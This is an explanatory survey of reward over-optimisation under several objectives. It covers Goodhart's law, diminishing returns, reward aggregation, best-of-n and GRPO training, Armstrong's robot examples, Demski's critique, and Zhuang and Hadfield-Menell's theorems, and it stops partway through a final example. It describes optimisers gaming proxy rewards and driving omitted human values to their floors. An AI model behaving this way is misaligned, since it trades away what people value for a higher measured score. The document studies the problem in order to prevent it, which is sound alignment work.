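# Reward over-optimisation with several objectives: diminishing returns and interactions between objectives

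## Proxies, objectives and diminishing returns: the basic ideas

Reward over-optimisation is the harm that comes from pushing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for success, too far. As an AI system, a company or a government department raises its score on the proxy, the thing people care about improves for a while and then gets worse. The full measure of how good an outcome is by people's own standards is called true utility, and usually nobody can write it down in full. Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) recounts his original 1975 remark, which was about statistical regularities that collapse once people try to use them for control. The familiar wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

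Most rewards in AI training combine several things. A language model may be rewarded for answering correctly, formatting the answer properly and keeping it short. Each thing that people value or reward is an objective, which papers also call an attribute, a feature or a channel. With several objectives, the damage from over-optimisation depends on how good the proxy is on average, but also on how quickly the returns from each objective diminish, whether the objectives help or hinder one another, and which formula combines them into a single number.

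### The over-optimisation curve

*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of when proxies fail, describes a university department that wants successful research and measures this by counting publications. At first, research success rises with the publication count. But staff have limited time, and the count doesn't measure originality or significance, so they begin to sacrifice these qualities to publish more. Eventually they flood the journals with variations of the same paper.

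As more effort goes into raising the publication count, the count keeps rising. Research success rises with it at first, but more and more slowly, until it peaks and then falls. Over-optimisation is the range of effort past that peak, where the proxy still rises and true utility falls. Neth adds that there may be no initial improvement, since some proxies lower true utility from the start.

The size of the loss from maximising a proxy depends on the point of comparison. Neth's ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best achievable outcome and the outcome that maximises the proxy, while actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting point and that same outcome. A department can have a large ideal loss and a negative actual loss if it ends up better off than it began but well short of the best it could have achieved.

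The essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often conflate. The first, that maximising a proxy raises true utility by less than maximising true utility directly would, is close to a tautology. The second, that true utility eventually falls as the proxy is maximised, is a substantive claim and is false for some pairs of proxy and goal. Expecting true utility to fall therefore requires an assumption about the proxy, human values or the world, and most of the dispute over reward over-optimisation is about what that assumption is.

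### Marginal gains and a budget of ten units

The marginal gain of an objective is the extra utility from one more unit of it, given how much there already is. If every unit adds the same amount, the objective is linear. If each unit adds less than the one before, the objective has diminishing returns, and the curve of total utility is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve lies below it. The natural logarithm is the standard example. Going from one unit to two adds 0.69 to the logarithm, from five to six adds 0.18, and from nine to ten adds 0.11.

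Diminishing returns do not imply an eventual decline. The logarithm, for example, rises forever, but more and more slowly. If outcomes are certain, maximising the logarithm of true utility instead of true utility itself does no harm, because whatever raises one raises the other. True utility falls only if the optimiser gives up something that contributes to it in exchange for a higher proxy value.

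A small example shows how much the shape of returns matters. Ten units of a resource are to be divided between two goods, the first with a weight of 0.501 and the second with a weight of 0.499. With linear returns, a unit is always worth 0.501 if it goes to the first good and 0.499 if it goes to the second, however the other units are allocated. The best plan therefore gives all ten units to the first good.

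Suppose now that the value of each good is the logarithm of its amount. If the first good gets x units, the total is 0.501 × ln(x) + 0.499 × ln(10 − x). One more unit of the first good is worth about 0.501/x, and one more unit of the second about 0.499/(10 − x). When these differ, moving a little of the resource to the good whose next unit is worth more raises the total. The two are equal at x = 5.01, where both are 0.1, so the best plan gives 5.01 units to the first good and 4.99 to the second.

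| Returns | Weights 0.501 and 0.499 | Weights 0.499 and 0.501 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 and 0 |
| Logarithmic | 5.01 and 4.99 | 4.99 and 5.01 | 6 and 4 |

Swapping two nearly equal weights moves the linear plan from one extreme to the other but moves the logarithmic plan by only 0.02 of a unit. The linear objective scores the extreme plan and an even split almost equally, at 5.01 and 5.00. The difference in true utility can be much larger. Suppose the true value of each good is ln(1 + amount), which is zero when the good is absent, whereas ln(amount) falls to minus infinity. An even split is then worth 1.79 and the extreme plan 1.20, a third less.

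The units in this example all cost the same. Where costs differ, the useful quantity is sensitivity, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines as an objective's marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost. This is the utility gained per small increase in the budget spent on that objective. The paper proves that when utility is concave and the cost function is convex, a state that uses the whole budget and has equal sensitivities for all objectives is the best one available. The 5.01 to 4.99 split applies that rule to two goods that cost one unit each.

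### Combining several objectives

An optimiser needs one number to maximise, so training with several rewards requires an aggregation rule, a function that combines them into one. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, reports language-model training with a weight of 1.0 on accuracy, 0.5 on format and 0.3 on length. The weights also fix the trade-offs between rewards, so one point of accuracy adds as much to that sum as two points of format, whether the model's formatting is poor or already good.

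An objective with fixed weights can still have diminishing returns. The logarithmic objective above, for example, applies a concave function to each reward before taking the weighted sum. Instead of adding the rewards, one could also multiply them or take only the lowest, so that a high score on one objective cannot make up for a very low score on another.

Whatever the rule, the optimiser can reach only some outcomes. The Pareto frontier is the set of reachable outcomes at which no objective can go up without another coming down. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy which rises with every objective at least drives the optimiser to this frontier. However, some points on the frontier may have very low true utility.

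We can plot the ten-unit case with the reward from the first good on one axis and the reward from the second on the other. With linear returns, the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), usually called flat. With returns of ln(1 + amount), the frontier runs from (2.40, 0) to (0, 2.40), and an even split gives (1.79, 1.79). A straight line between those ends would pass through only (1.20, 1.20), so this frontier is rounded, bulging outwards. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, explains that a small error in the weights shifts the outcome slightly on a rounded frontier but is likely to push it to one end of a flat one.

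Objectives may also affect one another directly. They are complementary if raising one makes the other easier to raise or more valuable, and conflicting if raising one lowers the other or makes it harder to raise. When objectives share a budget, using more of it on one leaves less for the others, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Neth uses the term "subset proxy" for a proxy that leaves out at least one objective that matters. In the ten-unit case, such a proxy might include the first good and ignore the second. Cross and colleagues use the term "trade-off proxy" for one that includes every objective but trades them off at the wrong rates.

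### How training applies the pressure

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward for each, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

Where answers are easy to check, as in arithmetic, a short program can supply the reward. For helpfulness or good writing, developers usually train a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements about which of two responses is preferable. It then scores new responses. The score is a proxy for the human judgements, which are themselves a proxy for what people want.

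Best-of-n sampling optimises for a reward model's score without changing the policy. The policy generates n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Increasing n optimises more strongly for that score.

Researchers often gauge optimisation pressure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from the one it started as. To compute it, they draw responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policy has not changed. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for the best of four responses, 5.9 for the best of a thousand and 10.0 for the best of sixty thousand.

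Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this scale to measure over-optimisation in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. As KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Because the gold scores come from a model, the experiment cannot measure any gap between human judgements and what people really intend.

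In the same work, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and that drift still adds to the divergence. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimisation pressure within one method, but a misleading way to compare two methods.

Many recent experiments with several rewards use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of responses, say eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result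 less likely.

Dividing by the spread discards the size of the differences. If seven responses earn 1.00 and one earns 0.99, the lower one receives −2.65, the same as if it had earned zero. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the general value as −√(n − 1) for a group of n responses, however small the gap.

With several rewards, the algorithm can either add the weighted rewards and then standardise the total within the group, as in the GRPO analysis of *Multi-Reward Hacking*, or standardise each reward separately and then combine them, as in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026). Standardising separately puts rewards with different natural scales on a common scale before they are combined.

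### Where the damage comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and two of their categories recur in work on reward models. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest proxy scores also selects large errors that raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy so far outside its ordinary range that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds.

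These categories describe how a proxy fails statistically, but not which feature of the reward causes the failure. The literature offers four explanations. Armstrong argues that people fear over-optimisation because their values have diminishing returns that are left out of the reward functions under discussion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the harm to objectives omitted from the proxy, because an optimiser keeps taking resources from them to increase the objectives the proxy includes. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can include every objective and still lead to a bad outcome if the exchange rates between them are wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true performance mainly to errors at the proxy's extremes, where the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

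## The view that we fear over-optimisation because our values have diminishing returns

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (December 2019), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a case in which over-optimisation is the right thing to do. An agent puts all its effort into one reward and ignores another that is almost as likely to be correct. He reasons that if people still find this behaviour alarming, they must know something about their values that the example leaves out. Part of what they know, he argues, is that their values have diminishing returns.

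### The robot and the two squares

A robot stands on one of three squares in a row. Each turn it can move one square to the left or right, or stay where it is. One candidate reward gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left-square reward and 49.9% to the right-square reward, and it cannot find out which is correct.

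A turn on the left is worth 0.501 in expectation, a turn on the right 0.499, and a turn in the centre nothing. A robot that shuttles between the two ends spends half its turns in the centre and averages 0.25 per turn. The best plan is therefore to go left and stay there forever. This is the same problem as the ten-unit budget with linear returns, with turns in place of units.

Armstrong then considers what an agent that cares only about turns on the right square would choose before learning the probabilities. As far as this agent knows, there is a 50% chance that its own reward is the more probable one. If the robot follows the more probable reward, it will spend either every turn on the right or none, so the agent expects 0.5 per turn. If the robot shuttles, the agent gets 0.25 per turn. Even a robot that split its time equally and crossed only once would give the agent slightly less than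 0.5 per turn, because it would lose a turn in the centre.

The agent that loses out would therefore have agreed to the policy in advance, and objects only once the odds turn out to be against it. It would have agreed even if the robot followed the less likely reward or picked one at random, since either gives the same expectation beforehand. Both sides reject a compromise that wastes turns in the centre.

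### Where the agreement breaks down

An agent should not always follow the likeliest reward, because doing so can fail to maximise expected reward, the probability-weighted sum of all the candidates. For the robot, the two rules agree, because time on one square is time away from the other and both squares are equally easy to reach. They can favour different actions when candidates overlap. Suppose the left-square reward has a probability of 40%, and two other rewards, at 30% each, are both earned by turns on the right. Following the likeliest reward takes the robot left, for an expected 0.4 a turn, while weighing all three takes it right, for 0.6. Armstrong assumes from here on that the agent weighs all the candidates. He adds that following the likeliest reward often does little harm in regressional Goodhart, where the average of the candidates is almost identical to the likeliest one.

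A more serious failure occurs when the true reward starts with too little probability. The right-square agent accepted the policy because it had an even chance of being the favourite. But proxies tend to be simple, human values are probably complicated, and many learning methods favour simple hypotheses. Under a common rule, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so a reward that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the probability. An agent that knew its reward started this low would have no reason to agree to the policy in advance. In the extreme case, the true reward is missing from the list of hypotheses and has no probability. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem in the area, and the hardest of his conditions to guarantee.

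The true reward may also be harder to optimise than the other candidate rewards. Increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" is much easier than making people's lives flourish, so an agent that considers both will get more expected reward for its effort from the variable. If there are many candidates, the agent will put its effort into the few that are easy to increase and not too unlikely, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Armstrong includes some cases of extremal Goodhart in this problem, since an agent will put more effort into a reward that can reach enormous values in strange situations than into one that extrapolates sensibly. He believes that putting all the rewards on a common scale solves the problem.

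### What changes when returns diminish

So far every turn on a square has earned the same reward. Armstrong now makes the reward diminish, so that a turn on a square where the robot has already spent n turns earns 1/(log n + 1). This formula is undefined at n = 0, so the first turn is assumed to earn 1, as before. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.30 after ten turns, 0.13 after a thousand and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong describes these returns as almost linear. He also discounts the future slightly. Without discounting, there would be no best plan, because the robot would have to spend infinitely many turns on the left before spending infinitely many on the right.

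The best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, for any discount rate and any starting probabilities above zero. To see why, suppose the robot visited the right square for the last time and then stayed on the left. The reward for another turn on the left would keep falling towards zero, while the reward for the next turn on the right would stay the same. A round trip to spend one turn on the right means giving up three turns on the left. Eventually those three turns would be worth less than the one on the right, even after discounting, so the robot would do better to go back, and no visit to the right square can be the last.

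The robot may take a long time to switch squares. If we ignore travel and discounting, a robot with a 90% belief in the left-square reward values its next left turn at 0.9/(ln n + 1) after n turns there, and its first right turn at 0.1. These are equal when ln n + 1 = 9, so the robot spends e^8, or about 2,981, turns on the left before it spends one on the right. It takes two turns on the right, because the second is also worth 0.1, and then returns to the left until it has spent about 1.5 million turns there.

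The following table compares this formula with two others. It shows how many of the first two million turns are spent on the right square, again without travel or discounting.

| Pay for the next turn after n turns on a square | 50.1% belief in left | 90% belief in left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/(ln n + 1) | about 970,000 | 3 |
| 1/n | 998,000 | 200,000 |

When the two rewards are almost equally likely, even Armstrong's very gentle curve replaces total neglect of one with a nearly even split. With a 90% belief in one reward, the other still gets turns "infinitely often", but this amounts to three turns in two million. If returns fall as 1/n, the total is roughly logarithmic, and the turns divide in proportion to the probabilities, as the ten units did in proportion to their weights. The result therefore shows that permanent neglect is specific to linear rewards, but it doesn't guarantee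 that the less likely reward gets a worthwhile share. To tell whether it does, someone would have to know how fast returns fall.

Diminishing returns also undo the agreement reached before the odds were known. With linear returns, a 50% chance of ten turns on the right is worth as much as a guaranteed five. If their value is instead ln(1 + turns), the 50% chance of ten is worth a third less than the guaranteed five, so the right-square agent would insist on a split.

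Armstrong argues that human values are like this. He writes that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't equivalent to an ideal one, and that a universe empty of humans or anything like them is a failure, not merely the zero of a linear scale. More precisely, he claims that if two small changes to the world cancel out, leaving it as good as before, making both a million times larger will typically leave it much worse.

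Suppose a world has 10 units of friendship and 10 of fun, and its value is the sum of their natural logarithms, 4.61. Adding 0.000009 units of friendship and removing 0.000009 units of fun lowers the value by less than a trillionth. Making both changes a million times larger leaves 19 units of friendship and 1 of fun, and the value falls to 2.94. The changes would cancel at any size under a linear utility function, but under a concave one the loss from a small exchange grows roughly with the square of its size, so an exchange a million times larger reduces the value by about a trillion times as much.

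Armstrong expects human values to have diminishing returns, and his evidence is the intuition about friendship and fun. That intuition is strong for things people need at least some of, but weaker for things whose value might keep growing at the same rate, such as the number of happy lives. He later allowed for values of that kind.

### Diminishing returns only protect values on the list

Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example in which returns diminish from the start and the agent still neglects most of what people value. Of 1,005 variables, people are known to care about five. They also care about 100 of the other thousand, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and each variable reaches roughly the square root of what the agent spends on it. If the proxy is the average of the five known variables, the agent spends 200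 on each, raising each to about 14, and leaves the other thousand at zero. Diminishing returns lead it to spread its budget evenly over the five, but spending on the other variables wouldn't raise the proxy.

Armstrong's remedy is to include the uncertainty in the utility function. The agent maximises the expected average of the 105 variables that people care about, and each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of being one of them. Armstrong also makes some unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value. The agent now raises the known variables to about 8, the ordinary unknown ones to about 0.8 and the stiff ones to about 0.02. This is still a poor outcome if human value is fragile, so that losing any one important thing ruins the whole.

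Armstrong therefore replaces the average with the minimum, so an outcome is only as good as the lowest variable that people care about. Once there are 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about none of them is below 2%, and the agent has to raise all the variables together, to about 0.6. He is pleased with this cautious behaviour, but it lowers the known variables from 8 to about 0.6.

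Caution doesn't always require diminishing returns. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but crushes some vases that they also valued. If they added a penalty for vases, the robot would crush some other valued object instead. Armstrong therefore has the robot treat the baby as one example of what people value, and infer that they value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. The robot then picks a nine-turn route through two unknown objects, with an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

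People may also underestimate how many things they value. In the same example, they first estimate that one object in twelve matters, then correct this to one in nine and then to one in six, when the truth is one in three. The robot can notice that the corrections always go the same way and raise its estimate straight to one in three, after which it risks only one object. All the penalties in this example add up. The robot is careful because a few extra turns do little harm and a detour is safe whichever objects matter, whereas the robot between the two squares had no such detour.

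In October 2019 Armstrong examined how little an agent would need to know. *All I know is Goodhart* treats true utility as the proxy plus an unknown difference. If every possible difference is as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel on average, and the agent maximises the proxy as if it were perfect. But people usually also believe that maximising the proxy would leave them worse off than some default policy. If the proxy rises and true utility does not, the difference must fall by at least as much as the proxy rises. This requirement rules out more of the possible differences on one side than on the other, so they no longer cancel.

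He illustrates this with a factory that aims to make nails and counts straight pieces of metal. The true goal, the number of nails, equals that count plus the difference between nails and pieces. Reversing the difference would give a goal of twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody has. Excluding such goals changes what the agent does, though perhaps not by much. As a commenter on the post objected, we learn little about other policies that score almost as high on the proxy in a different way from knowing that one extreme policy is bad. The post on the left-right robot, two months later, names diminishing returns as a more informative fact to include.

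By 2021 Armstrong had a more varied picture of human values. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* sorts variables into those that are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that become disastrous if they go negative, such as suffering. In the post, all the value from the first group is lost if a necessary variable falls below zero. This is an abrupt form of diminishing returns, because increasing a necessary variable beyond the threshold adds nothing.

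With this division, some errors matter much more than others. Misjudging how many of the candidate variables are necessary mostly rescales parts of the total. Treating a necessary variable as merely valuable can be ruinous, because the agent may trade it away for more of something else. Leaving out a key variable remains harmful under any method. Armstrong also moves away from maximising the minimum here. If only one in a million candidate variables is necessary, letting one of them go negative lowers the expected value by about a millionth, yet an agent that maximises the minimum would give up almost anything to prevent it.

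### Testing the claim about normalisation

Armstrong says that rescaling the rewards removes the hard-to-optimise problem entirely, although every method introduces small distortions. The simplest method, min-max normalisation, sets each reward to 0 at the worst achievable outcome and 1 at the best. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the range between these outcomes as the utility an agent would give up to stop a nemesis from taking over its decisions.

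The claim is correct for differences of scale. Suppose a sensible reward gives an ordinary plan 10 points and a bizarre plan none, while a flawed reward gives the ordinary plan 10 and the bizarre plan 1,000. If the sensible reward has a probability of 90%, the ordinary plan has an expected score of 10 and the bizarre plan 100, so the bizarre plan wins. After min-max normalisation the scores are 0.90 and 0.10, and the ordinary plan wins. But if the flawed reward has a probability of 60%, the bizarre plan wins even after normalisation, by 0.60 to 0.41. Rescaling removes the advantage of large numbers, but it doesn't solve the problem of giving the true reward too little probability.

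The stiff variables are a better test because the difficulty of raising them has nothing to do with units. Suppose each variable in that model is a separate candidate reward, rescaled by the highest value it could reach with the whole budget. The agent then puts as much of the budget into a stiff variable as into an ordinary unknown one. This is a real improvement for the stiff variables, which rise from about 0.02 to 0.13, but the ordinary ones are still at 0.8 because the same share of the budget raises a stiff variable less. Normalisation equalises effort, which isn't enough if the quality of the outcome depends on the worst-off variable.

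The result also depends on how the rewards are scaled. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes scaling each reward against a "random dictator", a policy that picks one candidate reward according to its probability and then maximises it. The method divides each reward by the gap between its best possible outcome and its expected outcome under this policy. The post points out that likely rewards benefit twice, since they start with more weight and are divided by a smaller gap. For two mutually exclusive rewards with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, so the ratio of effective weights rises from 9:1 to 81:1. If the true reward is the less likely one, this normalisation reduces its relative weight further.

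A commenter on that post objected that the result depends on when the agent normalises. If it normalises while unsure how large the universe is, and then learns that the universe is larger than expected, nearly all of its effort will shift to theories that value the total number of good lives. If the universe turns out to be smaller, those theories will get almost none. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but acknowledged that this changes the weights in a different way. Rescaling therefore prevents a reward from dominating because of its units, but "entirely" overstates what it does for a reward that is difficult to satisfy.

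### A true reward with less than half the weight

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) challenges the whole approach. He argues that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong utility functions is itself a slightly wrong utility function, and that there is no reason to expect it to withstand strong optimisation. Giving the true utility function a weight of 30% only sets the rate at which it is traded off against the other functions. It doesn't reserve 30% of the resources for it. If the weight is below one half, the best-scoring outcome may be one in which true utility is as low as possible.

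In the discussion below the post, Demski describes an agent that is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. An object that serves as both may be larger than either, in which case the agent does best to fill the universe with only paperclips or only staples. The left-right robot behaves in the same way. Demski finds this behaviour worrying for the same reason that Armstrong finds it acceptable.

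Armstrong replied that true utility can be driven to its minimum only if it is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when some key variable is lost, he wrote, the losses will probably be limited. Whether he is right depends on exactly which curves are steep, and where. Suppose the agent has ten units to divide, with a weight of 0.4 on true utility and 0.6 on a mistaken rival:

| Value of x units to true utility | Value of x units to the rival | Units for true utility |
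|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + x) | x | 0 |
| ln(1 + x) | ln(1 + x) | 3.8 |
| ln(x) | x | 0.67 |

In the top row, true utility has diminishing returns but gets no resources, because its first unit is worth 0.4 and every unit given to the rival is worth 0.6. It gets a good share when the rival also has diminishing returns, and a small one when its own value falls without limit as its resources approach zero, which is close to what Armstrong means by steep losses. So it isn't enough for human values to have diminishing returns. Either the mistaken candidates must have them too, or the agent must know that leaving human values with no resources is catastrophic.

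Demski agreed that the approach needs further assumptions, but was reluctant to make them about resources. He thought it more promising to rely on the overlap between plausible candidates, which all try to generalise from the same evidence about what people want. This overlap makes it harder to satisfy some candidates while completely failing the others. Armstrong explained that he had used "resources" as shorthand for a utility function close to a minimum over several features, softened so that a small shortfall in one can be made up elsewhere.

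Diminishing returns also reduce the value lost by hedging, which helps Armstrong's case. In the comments on his grid-world post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, objected that an agent which never settles what people value would keep using resources on things they don't care about, and that on a cosmic scale the waste could be astronomical. Armstrong answered that a known loss may be worth accepting to avoid a likely disaster, especially if human values have diminishing marginal utility in resources. Wasting half of all resources destroys half of the value if value is linear in resources, but if it is logarithmic, going from a million units to half a million lowers it from 13.8 to 13.1, or about 5%.

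### When the agent can ask

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, the robot has to act on its initial probabilities forever. This was the main objection of Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He thinks AI systems need to gather information about what people want, and that when they can, doing so is almost always better than optimising the most likely or the expected reward.

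Over 100 turns, ignoring travel, the robot's expected reward for staying on the left is 50.1. If it could give up one turn to ask a person which reward was correct, and got a reliable answer, it would collect 99. The returns here are linear, so a robot that can ask doesn't need diminishing returns to avoid neglecting the true reward. *reward function learning the learning process* describes an agent in this situation, whose best policy is to ask the human first which reward is the true one and then act on the answer. Its good behaviour depends on the learning process being "unriggable", meaning that the agent can't steer the answer towards whichever reward is easier to earn.

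Armstrong agreed that an agent will go wrong if it is in a learning process but behaves as if it weren't. His argument applies to the uncertainty that remains when there is nothing more to learn, or when the agent has no way to learn it. Language-model training often creates the second situation. When developers train a reward model on human judgements and then hold it fixed during reinforcement learning, the policy can't get more information from the people who made those judgements, and any errors in the reward model about the returns on those people's values remain for the rest of the run.

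## The view that leaving out any objective eventually does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a system that receives its objective once and then optimises it indefinitely. They argue that if the designers left out even one thing people value, the system will eventually leave people worse off, however sensible the rest of the objective is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised this worry earlier, in a remark that Neth quotes. He said that a system optimising a function of only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, including variables that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their model to show when those extreme values do harm.

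### A shared budget and a floor under every objective

In the model, a human has preferences but can't change the world, while a robot can change it. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and true utility rises with each one. A cost function also rises with each objective, and the robot can only reach states whose cost is within a fixed budget. Each objective also has a minimum value.

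The human can describe only some of the objectives, so the robot receives a proxy based on that subset. The proxy can be any continuous function that increases with each objective it includes. The robot then moves through feasible states, and in the long run the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model doesn't specify the path the robot takes, so its theorems apply to any sufficiently strong optimiser but can't be used to estimate how soon the harm occurs.

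By Theorem 1, if the robot settles at some state, every omitted objective is at its floor there. Suppose an omitted objective were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy. The robot could then use that budget to increase a listed objective and raise the proxy, so it would not have settled.

This argument depends on every objective drawing on the shared budget, but not on diminishing returns. If happier users took fewer resources to keep engaged, for example, lowering their well-being might not free any of the budget.

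The proof also doesn't assume that people value the objectives on the list. Neth points out that it therefore covers proxies that are merely correlated with something valuable. Suppose people care only about x, and the robot maximises y because the two usually rise together. If both draw on the same budget, the robot eventually pushes x to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

An objective can reach its floor without disaster. That floor may still leave people comfortable, or the objective may matter so little that people gain more from the others than they lose from this one. Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether people end up better or worse off than they started.

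### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 2 addresses this with a condition called compactness. For any chosen level of utility, it concerns the set of all feasible states that are at least that good, ignoring the floors for now. The set is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Moving far enough in any direction must then lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

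Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds at every utility level if and only if every proxy that omits an objective leads to unlimited harm. Unlimited harm means that, for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes true utility to that level or below, provided that an omitted objective can fall low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and at least as good as the chosen level. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted objective a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. As the proxy value approaches its maximum, the robot must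 therefore leave the acceptable states and not return.

An example from Neth shows what happens without compactness. There are two goods, the budget limits x + y to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. A robot can keep lowering x by two units and raising y by one forever without changing utility. A proxy that counts only y does no harm, because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If neither good can fall below zero, the robot ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where utility is 10, the highest the budget allows. A proxy that counts only x leads to x = 5 and y = 0, where utility is 5, and utility falls without limit as the floor under y is lowered.

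So leaving out an objective can do serious harm even if returns and costs are constant, but whether it does depends on which one the designers leave out. Under compactness, no choice of subset is safe in the long run.

One referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, restated Theorem 2 as saying that moving arbitrarily far can fail to lower utility arbitrarily only if one can move arbitrarily far without lowering it arbitrarily. Put this way, the theorem is close to a tautology, and the referee was unsure whether that counted for or against the paper. The area chair recommended the paper partly for "formalizing accepted lore". It is more informative to ask which utility and cost functions satisfy the condition.

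### Sensitivity and the recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer it with sensitivity, the marginal utility of an objective divided by its marginal resource cost. Their Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together are enough for compactness:

1. The sensitivity of each objective never rises as the objective increases, and it tends to zero.
2. Utility and cost are both additively separable. Each is a sum with one term per objective, so the value and cost of one objective don't depend on the level of any other.
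3. The marginal cost of every objective always stays above some fixed positive number.

Under the budget, the listed objectives can keep rising only if something else falls. As they rise, their sensitivity approaches zero, while the sensitivity of whatever is falling stays the same or grows. Past some point, each unit of budget that the robot moves to a listed objective destroys more utility than it creates. The third condition ensures that the robot keeps moving budget, so the losses add up without limit.

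Sensitivity can fall because extra units of an objective are worth less or because they take more resources to produce. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the result mentions only the first reason, although the whole effect in the paper's illustration comes from the rising use of resources.

The example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, so a unit of any of them is always worth 1. The budget, which represents users' limited attention and screen space, requires the sum of the four squares to be at most 100. Raising an objective by one unit from level s therefore uses about 2s of the budget, and the objective's sensitivity is 1/(2s). Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality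 in the proxy.

The system starts with a chronological or random feed, which has high diversity and well-being. Suppose these two start at 7, the other two at 1, and the floors are at zero. The robot could, for example, take the following route.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
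| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the two omitted objectives each have 0.07, so the designers should want to optimise the proxy. At the peak, all four sensitivities are 0.1. Late in the process, revenue and engagement are at 0.07 and the omitted objectives at 0.5, and the final step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers true utility by 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a curve with the same rise and fall, and they report an eventual net loss for every pair of objectives the designers could have chosen.

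They attribute these losses to Theorem 2, but the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. In this example the robot would have no reason to push diversity below zero, because the square of a negative number also uses up budget. With the starting values above, optimising a proxy that left out only well-being would bring the other three to 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, which is below the maximum of 20 but above the starting 16.

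The second condition, additive separability, is also restrictive. The same referee called it an incredibly strong assumption and thought Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell should have written it out in the formulas, where readers would notice it. It probably fails for engagement and community well-being, since a community's well-being is likely to affect what a unit of engagement is worth. Proposition 1 doesn't cover such a case, although compactness may still hold.

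### Two goods and two starting points

A smaller example from Neth shows the role of the starting point. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below zero. Resources are limited so that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, which means each extra unit of a good uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64.

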